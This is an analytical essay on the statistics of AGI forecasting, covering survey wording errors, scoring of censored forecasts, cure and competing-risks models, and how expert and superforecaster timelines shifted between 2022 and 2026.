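The panel's first wave showed how easily a forecast of a vote can be mistaken for a forecast of the outcome. In the summer of 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would best match reality.

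A blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, credits another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, with catching the mistake, and shows that the white paper had mixed up three questions. Its main text gave a probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked for a share of the votes. Even a perfect reasoner would give different answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

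0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

A share of the votes is even harder to interpret. An expert could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", or because they see a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The description of the scenarios was also three and a half pages long, and at least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, later admitted misreading the question.

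The institute corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, defended the design of the question. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast of progress. Karger added that asking about the panel is useful when a respondent would stubbornly say "rapid" whatever happened. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, which is fair, since it concerned one question out of 18. titotal replied that you can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel using one number, and suggested asking for the two views separately.

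The Wave 8 question is better, because it asks for the probability of a majority and not for the size of the vote. But an answer of 80% still combines a belief about AGI with a belief about the panel. If x is the chance that AGI exists before 2100, a the chance that a majority agrees if it does, and b the chance that a majority agrees if it doesn't, then

0.80 = a·x + b·(1 − x)

With titotal's values of 90% for a and 20% for b, x is 86%. If the panel always recognises AGI but has the same 20% chance of a false alarm, x is 75%. So the distortion can be in either direction, though it is modest for probabilities this high. It may be smaller in practice, because many respondents probably ignored the panel and answered about AGI itself.

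A panel also takes time to recognize AGI. If it needed five years to agree, a vote in 2050 would mean AGI had existed since 2045, and AGI that first appeared in 2098 would not count. The heading of the 2026 post omits the vote, much as the 2025 paper did, but this time the text gives the question correctly.

*Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, from Imagining the Digital Future, reports a poll that set a higher standard of agreement. In it, 45% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49% thought it somewhat or very unlikely. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 could reasonably answer "unlikely", because scientists might still be arguing about it five years later. The 45% is a share of respondents rather than a probability, so it doesn't conflict with the 20% chance that the typical LEAP expert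 gives to a majority vote by 2039.

The panelists also needed a shared definition of AGI, but the Forecasting Research Institute post gives two. A footnote, unlike the main text, defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could beat nine out of ten lawyers without beating the best one, so anyone who had the footnote's standard in mind should have given later dates.

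Neither definition is the same as transformative AI. In the same wave, experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 24% probability to "technology of the millennium", a level that includes agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, and 11% to the level above it, for a total of 35%. Their overall chance of an agreed AGI by 2039 was about 20%. The 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, which may explain some of the difference. But some experts seem to expect AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did before a majority of the panel would call it AGI.

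### What had changed since 2022

The institute had collected similar forecasts four years earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts wrote forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. For long-run questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. One question relied on a single person to judge whether AGI exists, even fewer than LEAP used. It asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, who had co-run the 2012–2013 survey, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. He would be 127 in 2100, so the forecasts for that year evidently didn't depend on whether he would still be alive.

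Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians. The tournament asked for overall probabilities, and the conditional timing comes from dividing the figure for 2050 by the one for 2100:

| Group | By 2050 | By 2100 | Share of the 2100 figure that falls by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | over 40% | 80% | over 50% |
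| Experts, 2022 | 45.5% | 85% | 54% |
| Experts, 2026 | 40% | 80% | 50% |

Between 2022 and 2026, superforecasters roughly doubled their probability that AGI will arrive by 2050. Almost all of the increase came from expecting AGI sooner, not from greater confidence that it will arrive this century. If they had raised their probability of arrival by 2100 from 74.8% to 80% but kept their old timing, their probability for 2050 would have risen only to 22%. Their median date, given arrival by 2100, moved from somewhere in the 2060s to 2047. The experts hardly changed their forecasts of whether or when AGI will arrive.

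The result for experts is weak evidence of stability, because only 12 to 15 of the 89 answered the Bostrom question. With a dozen people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The group also included specialists in nuclear weapons and biology, and only five of those who answered specialised in AI. LEAP's experts are a different and much larger sample. The superforecasters are easier to compare, since both projects recruited people with the same kind of forecasting record, but only 27 to 32 of them answered in 2022.

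Differences in definition are a bigger problem. After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers asked directly for the chance of AGI by 2070. Here AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median answer from 78 superforecasters was 13%. Those who had also forecast Bostrom's opinion had given 21% for 2050 and 74.9% for 2100, which suggests about 40% for 2070. The organisers offered no rewards for accuracy the second time, and the samples only partly overlap. Even so, the gap between 13% and 40% is at least as large as the change in superforecasters' 2050 figure over the next four years.

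Some of the forecasts were inconsistent. In the later survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. For the same growth by 2100, in a question that didn't use the words "transformative AI", the median was 3%. Experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so these forecasts depended on the label as well as on the event.

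The shift towards earlier dates is probably real despite these problems. LEAP's AGI has to do only non-physical work, so its forecast dates should be earlier than those for a full substitute for human labour. But an easier definition can't explain why superforecasters also changed their minds when the same people answered the same question twice. Between the first and eighth waves of LEAP, their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 on Silver's ten-level scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. Superforecasters had more to correct, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that they and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most.

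Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the tournament did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the forecasts closed, and the systems that followed seem to have changed views more than the discussion did.

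The finding that superforecasters barely changed their minds about "whether" is less secure, because it rests on the Bostrom question alone, but it has a plausible explanation. Hadshar records that the obstacles teams listed in 2022 included a catastrophe that sets humanity back by decades, legislation against AI, an unknown theoretical impossibility and the difficulty of convincing Bostrom. Faster progress in AI does little to remove most of these, so it would make AGI arrive sooner, if it arrives at all, without resolving much of the doubt about whether it will.

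A forecaster can give a 95% date for an event only if π is at least 95%, and one team ran into this limit. Another tournament question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Forecasters had to give 5%, 50% and 95% dates, and the superforecasters' medians were 2035, 2060 and 2120. The highest forecast on this team was that no system would ever pass, on the grounds that the chance of human extinction in the long run was above 5%, which would put π below 95%.

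## Scoring date forecasts while some of the events have not happened

If AGI arrives in 2031, everyone who said it never would will have been wrong. No date could prove them right, because AGI could still arrive later. Someone who was certain of AGI by 2050, however, will have been wrong if it hasn't arrived by then. People who rely on forecasts still have to decide whom to trust when only some of the predicted events have happened.

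### Why the missing events count

Suppose Ivy and Ben forecast the same ten milestones. Ivy gives each one a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and Ben gives each one 50%. Five arrive in that time. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

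| Forecaster | Brier score on the five arrivals | Brier score on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy (90% each) | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Ben (50% each) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ivy looks almost perfect if we score only the events that have happened. Someone who expects everything soon can't do badly on that score, because it leaves out the events that would count against her, the ones that still haven't happened.

Comparing forecast dates with arrival dates makes careful forecasters look too late when only some of the events have happened. If many milestones have a constant hazard and a median wait of ten years, 29% of them will have arrived after five years, half of those within the first 2.3 years. Judged by these arrivals alone, a forecaster who predicted exactly this hazard and median would seem to have predicted waits about four times too long.

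Statisticians call an event censored if they know only that it had not happened when observation stopped. The usual remedy is to score both kinds of case. An event that arrives at time t adds ln f(t), where f is the probability per year that the forecaster gave to that moment. An event still missing at time T adds ln(1 − F(T)), the log of the probability that the forecaster gave to a wait at least that long. In a cure model these become ln(π · f_u(t)) and ln(1 − π · F_u(T)). For Nora, who expects AI soon or never, and Carl, who is certain that it will come but slowly, the scores are as follows, and higher is better:

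| What happens | Nora | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in year 5 | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| AI arrives in year 30 | −6.3 | −4.4 |
| No AI by year 20 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| No AI by year 40 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| No AI by year 100 | −0.8 | −3.5 |

Someone certain that AI will never arrive would score 0, the best possible score, in the last three rows and minus infinity in the first two. They would have the best possible score every year until AI arrives, and after that no later forecast could make up for the minus infinity.

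The score at year T depends only on the forecaster's curve up to T. If two people agree about the next 40 years, but one expects the event to happen after that and the other expects it never to happen, their scores will be the same throughout those 40 years, whatever happens.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

AGI is a single event, so any track record has to come from other events. For the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). At least 24 people considered each milestone. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in under a year, whether or not it chose to. As with HLMI, the analysis averaged fitted gamma curves. On those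 averages, 20 of the 32 milestones had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Respondents answered in May and June 2016, so the ten years ended in May and June 2026.

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts at an earlier point. He used the median dates from people who had given years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and noted which of these probabilities each milestone had reached five and a half years after the survey, counting it as 10% if it had reached none. Then he checked which milestones someone had publicly achieved by February 2023, a year later, because "feasible" allows a lab a year to do the work. He counted ten, with a 90% interval from 7 to 15, while the experts had expected about nine.

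Their Brier score was 0.21, and the published dates are enough to reproduce it. Six milestones arrived despite a forecast of 10%, 18 with that forecast did not, seven had a forecast of 50%, and one had a forecast of 90% and arrived:

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21

Levermore calls this a fairly good result. If the experts had made all their dates 1.5 times later, they would have scored about 0.27, and if they had made them 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. But giving every milestone the same 28% chance, the share the experts expected to arrive, would have scored 0.22. The experts were about right on how many milestones would arrive, but their forecasts of which ones would arrive improved their score little. They did know something about the order, since shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones gives 0.27 on average. Levermore suspected that rounding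 each probability down had made their score worse, but drawing straight lines between their dates gives 0.22, so rounding made little difference.

Scoring only the ten events that had happened would have made the experts look very inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.56. A forecaster who gave every event a 90% chance would have scored 0.01 on those ten, but 0.56 on all 32.

Reading probabilities from the same straight lines also shows where the experts went wrong:

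| Type of milestone | Number | Expected | Met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and answering questions | 8 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Images and speech | 5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Games | 8 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Songs and fiction | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |

### The same milestones in 2026

Levermore's verdicts are nearly four years old, and AI's progress in mathematics has since made two of them out of date. One milestone was for AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The experts' median date for a 10% chance of this was 2031, and for a 50% chance it was 2051. In July 2026, several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September a group of 10,000 AI agents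 at OpenAI settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. After these results, it would be hard to argue that AI still can't match the best Putnam entrants.

The other mathematical milestone had a 50% date of 2066. It required AI to come up with theorems worthy of top journals and prove them, routinely and autonomously. AI can now prove such theorems, but it is less clear whether it meets the other requirements, because mathematicians directed the Navier–Stokes agents and people had posed the problem.

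A month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Levermore judged two language milestones unmet. One was writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, and the other was translating as well as an untrained bilingual person. Both are almost certainly feasible now. That makes 11 clear successes and probably 14.

The other 18 include all three robot milestones and six of the eight games. Many require a special contest or a blind test. For example, the Go milestone requires an AI to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played. Grace and colleagues estimate that the champion Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games, and that AlphaGo, the system that beat him, had trained on perhaps a hundred million. A lab might have been able to win such a contest for years without being interested in holding one, so Levermore's "no" from 2023 is weak evidence of what AI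 can do now.

Because of Levermore's extra year, the ten-year forecasts also can't have a final score until mid-2027. A lab that manages to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in spring 2027 could have started the work in spring 2026. Until mid-2027, every milestone not yet reached is censored.

The phrase "20 of the 32" also makes the experts sound more confident than they were. It counts milestones with at least even odds, and a forecaster who gives 20 events a 50% chance each expects only ten of them to happen. By the median dates Levermore used, 28 milestones had at least even odds of being met within ten years, but the experts' probabilities for all 32 add up to between 18 and 19. Since 14 have probably been met, another four or five within the ten years would match the experts' forecast.

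Fifteen of the milestones had a median 50% date exactly ten years out. Levermore counted six of these as met by February 2023, so two more would bring the total to over half. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years can also be scored at the ten-year mark, since that was the first date they were asked about. They gave a 27.5% chance to AI composing a US top 40 song by then, while those asked for dates gave 50%. The milestones could eventually show which way of asking produces more accurate forecasts, which the single HLMI question can't.

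### What a cure model could estimate

Here, π can be a share of a real population, as in a cancer trial. It is the share of the 32 milestones that will ever become feasible. Assuming the experts were right about timing for the milestones that can arrive, and each milestone has the same chance π of being one of them, a milestone that the experts gave probability p of arriving by the time of Levermore's scoring had a chance π · p of having arrived and 1 − π · p of not having arrived. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual outcomes for all 32 milestones gives the likelihood of the whole record, which is highest when π is about 95%, with a 95% interval from roughly 56% to 100%.

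So the record is consistent with every milestone being reachable, but also with two in five never being reachable. The estimate depends heavily on a single game. The experts had given AI about an 80% chance of beating the best human players at *Angry Birds* by then, but it had not done so, and leaving out that one failure raises the estimate to 100%.

The assumption about timing matters more. If reachable milestones tend to come 1.5 times sooner than the experts said, the expected number of arrivals rises from 9 to 15, and a π of about 66% would give the ten that Levermore counted. A low π with fast timing can give the same count as a high π with slow timing, just as Nora and Carl gave the same probability for year 20.

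Longer observation would help, but ten years would be too short because, by the experts' dates, about 42% of the reachable milestones would still not have happened. The ratio r, the check for sufficient follow-up, would therefore be at least 0.42, more than eight times the recommended limit of 0.05. The interval is also too narrow because the calculation treats the milestones as independent, although a slowdown in computing power or a new training method would affect many of them together. Even a precise π for these 32 tasks would not apply to AGI, because AGI is not a random draw from the same list.

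Short deadlines remove most of the censoring. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. A year later, all but one item had an outcome, the exception arising because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasters were less accurate on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, predicting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion.

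But people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on one-year questions as people who expected it later, so the results didn't favour either side of the long-run disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration, and one-year questions only partly solve that problem.

### A "whether" settled early

Sometimes an event happens soon after it is forecast, which settles whether it will happen. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median forecasts as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60%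 by 2040. For 2040, the middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%, and the most doubtful tenth of experts gave 10% or less.

The Navier–Stokes question was one of the seven, and OpenAI announced its result about a year after the survey. The Riemann hypothesis was another. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it in November 2026, found with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

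If the 2040 question resolves as yes, an expert who gave 30% gets a Brier score of 0.49, and one who gave 81% gets 0.04. The scores differ greatly, but the outcome is only modest evidence about the forecasters, because it was 0.81/0.30 = 2.7 times as likely on the second expert's view as on the first's. A reader who had trusted them equally should now give the second expert's view about 73% of the weight. Three such successes, if independent, would raise the odds to 20 to 1, but the Riemann hypothesis hardly counts as a second independent success, since the two results came within three months of each other and probably reflect the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics. A success refutes only a forecast of 0%. Even the 10% forecasters could have been well calibrated, because events that deserve a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

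Many of the forecasters who gave low numbers doubted that the current type of AI could solve these problems at all. One expert wrote that it did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work". The proofs show that they were wrong about whether it could. Others gave low numbers because of the prize rules, and the proofs do little to weaken their argument. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

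Under those rules, a result from September 2026 can't settle the question before September 2028. The forecasts for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as no, and an expert who gave 10% will get a good score even though AI had already done the mathematics by then. The 2030 forecasts could resolve as yes or no. The only earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication, and a similar delay would push this award past 2030.

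Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, had a stricter version, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 7.3% chance to dates after January 2070. The Navier–Stokes result might not count, because mathematicians directed the OpenAI agents. A separate Metaculus question, by the user isinlor (2020), was whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem. Forecasters put the chance at 38% in November 2025. This question is about "whether" and has a natural end, because it closes when a human or machine solves a problem.

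### Metaculus and the year 2200

Journalists and researchers often look to Metaculus for a current forecast of when AGI will arrive. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a range that ends in December 2199, but forecasters can also assign probability beyond that date. That probability covers both the possibility that such a system is devised later and the possibility that it never is.

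Scoring follows the method for censored events. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the score is based on the log of the density that the forecaster gave to the date AGI arrives or, if it doesn't arrive within the range, the log of the total probability they gave to later dates. Some questions with shorter ranges have already resolved past the end. Metaculus cites one about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster, which resolved as later than 29 March 2022, the last date available.

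The rule rewards honesty on average, but for AGI the two sides of that average come due at very different times. In February 2025 the community left 1.7% beyond 2199. Suppose a forecaster who agrees about the conditional timing leaves 20% there instead. If AGI arrives within the range, the larger tail lowers her log score by

ln(0.983/0.80) ≈ 0.21

and if it doesn't, the larger tail raises her score by

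ln(0.20/0.017) ≈ 2.5

Assigning probability to distant dates could lower a forecaster's score in 2030, but nobody forecasting today will be alive in 2200 to benefit from it. Forecasters who care about their scores during their lifetimes therefore have a reason to reduce that probability.

Another rule weakens the incentive in both directions. Metaculus averages scores over the full planned life of a question, and if the event comes early, it counts the score as zero for the remaining time. It does this because a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can resolve early only as yes. Without the zeros, people could gain by forecasting close to 100% at first and lowering the number near the deadline. The AGI question opened in August 2020 and runs for 179 years. If it resolved in November 2030, zeros would cover 94% of the period being averaged.

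Most readers see the median. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus listed a median of 8 November 2030 for the general system, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. An easier question by the user Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, had a median of 3 September 2027, with a middle half from September 2026 to November 2029. The listing does not include the tail, and the upper quartile for the general system shows only that the tail can't hold more than 25% of the probability.

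The known tails are much smaller. For the general system, the tail fell from 2.7% in December 2024, when the median was January 2032, to 1.7% in February 2025, when the median was April 2030. For the weakly general system, the Metaculus forecast in December 2024 put 1.0% of its probability after January 2200.

The median would be a poor way to detect a change in these numbers. If forecasters kept the same conditional timing but raised the tail to 20%, the general system's median would shift to the 62.5% point of their conditional distribution, around 2033. In October 2025, the published median was June 2033. Its later move to November 2030 could reflect faster expected progress, less doubt that AGI will ever arrive, or both.

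The Metaculus community prediction can have a small tail even when a minority of users are firm sceptics, because it is a median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The same would be true of the median forecast from the divided panel of ten experts.

Forecasters who state π directly can give quite different numbers. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) updated its AGI timelines, two of its members put the probability that AGI ever arrives at between 80% and 90%, leaving at least 10% for "never", because of the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. If they are right about that risk, part of the probability beyond 2199 covers futures in which there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

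## War, bans and pauses as competing events

Expert surveys often tell respondents to ignore the kind of catastrophe that the two Samotsvety forecasters had in mind. Müller and Bostrom report that in 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at a conference for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom's own survey instead asked respondents to assume no "major negative disruption" to science. Grace and colleagues kept that assumption for HLMI but not for FAOL.

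The assumption rules out one reason to answer "never". Müller and Bostrom put it in the same question as the "never" box, so someone who thought HLMI feasible but expected a nuclear war to end computer science had no reason to click the box. The 28 people who clicked it for the 90% date should have meant that machines can't do the work, or that nobody would ever build them. Readers who want to know whether HLMI will actually arrive have to account for the chance of such a war separately.

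Forecasts under the 2011 wording have to allow for a ban, since a ban isn't a catastrophe. Under the later wording, some respondents will count a ban on training large AI models as a major disruption of science, and others won't, reasoning that physics and medicine would continue as before. The treatment of bans hardly mattered in 2012, but it matters more now that AI companies have paused training and some of their critics want a treaty.

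### A hazard for each event

A forecaster needs a competing-risks model to add wars back into a forecast. *Competing Risks* (Rodríguez, 2001) introduces the idea with women who start using an intrauterine device. A woman may become pregnant by accident, the device may come out, or she may have it removed. Each event has its own hazard, and once the device is gone it can no longer fail to prevent a pregnancy.

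For AI, let h₁(t) be the chance per year that it arrives and h₂(t) the chance per year that something stops it permanently, in both cases given that neither has happened yet. The probability that neither has happened by time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du), with u running from 0 to t

The probability that AI has arrived by time t, allowing for the possibility that the stop comes first, is the cumulative incidence of AI:

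F₁(t) = ∫ h₁(u) S(u) du, with u running from 0 to t

S contains both hazards because AI can arrive at time u only if neither event has happened before then. The cumulative incidence of the stop, F₂, has the same form as F₁, with h₂ in place of h₁, and F₁, F₂ and S add up to 1. The two hazards determine π, the probability that AI ever arrives, which is the level at which F₁ flattens out, whereas in the cure model the forecaster chooses π directly.

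If both hazards are constant, the integral has a simple solution:

F₁(t) = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂) × (1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t))

Suppose that AI has a 4% chance of arriving each year and a permanent stop has a 0.5% chance. AI then arrives eventually with probability 0.04/0.045 = 0.89, not 1. The chance that it arrives within 25 years is 0.89 × (1 − e^(−1.125)), or 60%, compared with 63% if nothing could stop it. Among the futures in which AI does arrive, the median wait is ln 2/0.045 = 15.4 years, while without the stop it would be ln 2/0.04 = 17.3. Other values for the stop give:

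| Permanent stop, per year | AI ever arrives | AI within 25 years | Median wait, if AI arrives | Overall 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% | 17.3 years | 17.3 years |
| 0.5% | 89% | 60% | 15.4 years | 18.4 years |
| 1% | 80% | 57% | 13.9 years | 19.6 years |
| 2% | 67% | 52% | 11.6 years | 23.1 years |
| 4% | 50% | 43% | 8.7 years | none |

In the table, a bigger threat to AI goes with earlier arrivals because the stop mostly removes late ones, leaving arrivals that are earlier on average. Nothing in the table speeds AI up. At 0.5% a year, the stop prevents about 2.5% of arrivals due in year 5, which are exposed to it for only five years, but 22% of those due in year 50, which are exposed for 50 years.

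Three people who agree about both hazards could therefore give three different medians. Someone who imagines a world with no disruption, as the HLMI question requires, should say 17.3 years. Someone who assumes that AI will arrive, as LEAP's panelists did for their dates, should say 15.4. Someone who allows for a stop and gives the date by which AI is 50% likely to have arrived should say 18.4. These differences are small, but if the hazard of a stop were 2% a year, the second and third answers would differ by about a factor of two.

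The same arithmetic gives a rough correction to the best-known survey date, the 2023 forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A constant hazard that reaches 50% in those 24 years is about 2.9% a year. Adding a 0.5% annual hazard of a permanent stop moves the 50% date only to 2049, but lowers π, the probability that HLMI ever arrives, to 85%. The reduction is larger for people who expect slower progress, because a stop has more time to happen first. If the hazard of HLMI is 1% a year, the same stop hazard lowers π to 67%.

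### How the two waits depend on each other

The formula with constant hazards is usually read as describing two independent events. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proved that observing which event came first, and when, cannot show whether the two are independent.

In one model of competing risks, an animal is exposed to several causes of death. Each cause has a potential survival time, which is the age at which it would kill the animal if it were the only danger. An experimenter sees only the shortest of these times and which cause it belongs to. Statisticians call the chance of surviving one cause on its own "net" and the chances with all the causes operating together "crude". A survey that tells people to assume no disruption asks for a net probability, but we can only observe outcomes with all the causes operating, which are evidence about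 crude probabilities.

Tsiatis showed that a model with independent causes, each with its own hazard, can reproduce any set of crude probabilities exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the causes are independent. In his example, the first cause has a constant hazard of 0.1, so 37% of animals would survive to age 10 if nothing else could kill them. He linked this cause to a second one, so that animals that resist one for longer tend to die of the other sooner. With a moderate link, an analyst who had perfect data but assumed independence would estimate that figure at 14%.

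In the worked example, by year 25 AI has arrived with probability 60%, a stop has come first with probability 7.5%, and neither has happened with probability 32.5%. Now suppose that nothing could stop AI. How much more likely it would be depends on what would have happened in the futures that the stop cut short:

| If the stop had not happened, AI would have | AI within 25 years with no stops | AI ever with no stops |
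|---|---|---|
| arrived almost at once | 68% | 100% |
| kept its 4% chance each year | 63% | 100% |
| never arrived | 60% | 89% |

All three rows are consistent with the same crude probabilities. The range is narrow here only because the stop is rare. With a stop at 4% a year, the 25-year figure could be anywhere from 43% to 86%.

Medical researchers can sometimes get around the theorem. Heckman and Honoré showed in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that data on individual cases, such as patients' ages or treatments, can reveal the dependence under certain conditions. This requires many cases that differ from each other. Forecasters have only one world and one arrival, so they have to argue for whatever dependence they assume.

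War, bans and pauses seem unlikely to be independent of progress towards AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) point out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that such progress could itself raise the odds of war and regulation. A country that expects its rival to build a decisive weapon has a reason to attack first, and governments are more likely to ban a technology that is about to work than one that has stalled.

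This kind of dependence can change π considerably. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with a 7% chance of arrival each year, or slow, with a 1% chance. If a permanent stop has a 0.5% chance each year in both cases, π, the probability that AI eventually arrives, is 80%. If only fast progress provokes a stop, at 1% a year, π rises to 94%, because slow progress would leave the most time for a stop and now carries no risk of one. If stops occur only when progress is slow, also at 1% a year, perhaps because the same economic decline causes both, π is 75%. The average chance of a stop in the first year is 0.5% in all three versions.

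### Five ways to derail AGI before 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They broke its arrival by 2043 into a series of conditions on software, hardware and society, estimated each one, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. Five of the conditions are that particular events do not derail the project. They also made a version for 2100:

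| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation does not derail AGI | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail AGI | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail AGI | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail AGI | 95% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 72% |
| AGI arrives | 0.4% | 41% |

The essay's 70% chance that war does not derail AGI comes from a 40% chance of a severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2042, which multiply to a 30% chance of derailment. The low forecast for 2043 is mostly due to technical factors, however, since removing all five derailments would raise it only from 0.4% to about 1.1%.

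A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum strongly criticized the multiplication in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, calling it needlessly conjunctive because success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, could compensate for expensive chips. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean by requiring each quantity to be above its own mean. That gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, but the right answer is 50%.

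One of the two authors replied that they multiply "cascading conditional probabilities", meaning that each figure assumes all the earlier conditions hold. If they really did this, the multiplication is valid. The rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

holds however strongly the events depend on each other. The reply adds that the unconditional probabilities of some steps would be far lower, because progress on AGI would speed them up.

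It is still unclear whether every step is necessary, and whether anyone can reliably estimate the later steps on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Small errors matter a great deal when many factors are multiplied. Ten conditions at 60% each give a total of 0.6%, while ten at 80% each give 11%. The author also argued that the low total results from their uncertainty about each component, as most of their estimates are far from 0% or 100%. But a forecast of 0.4% is very confident, even if the forecaster is unsure about every input.

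The objection about compensation hardly affects the derailments, because no algorithm makes up for a nuclear war. They have a different problem, which is that a war can derail AGI only if it comes first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that early arrival leaves less time for derailment, but a single factor for the whole period can easily miss this. Suppose that AI has a 4% chance of arriving each year, and that derailments are spread evenly over the 20 years to 2043 so as to leave a 38% chance of avoiding them all. Multiplying the two probabilities gives AI a 21% chance:

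(1 − e^(−0.8)) × 0.38 ≈ 0.21

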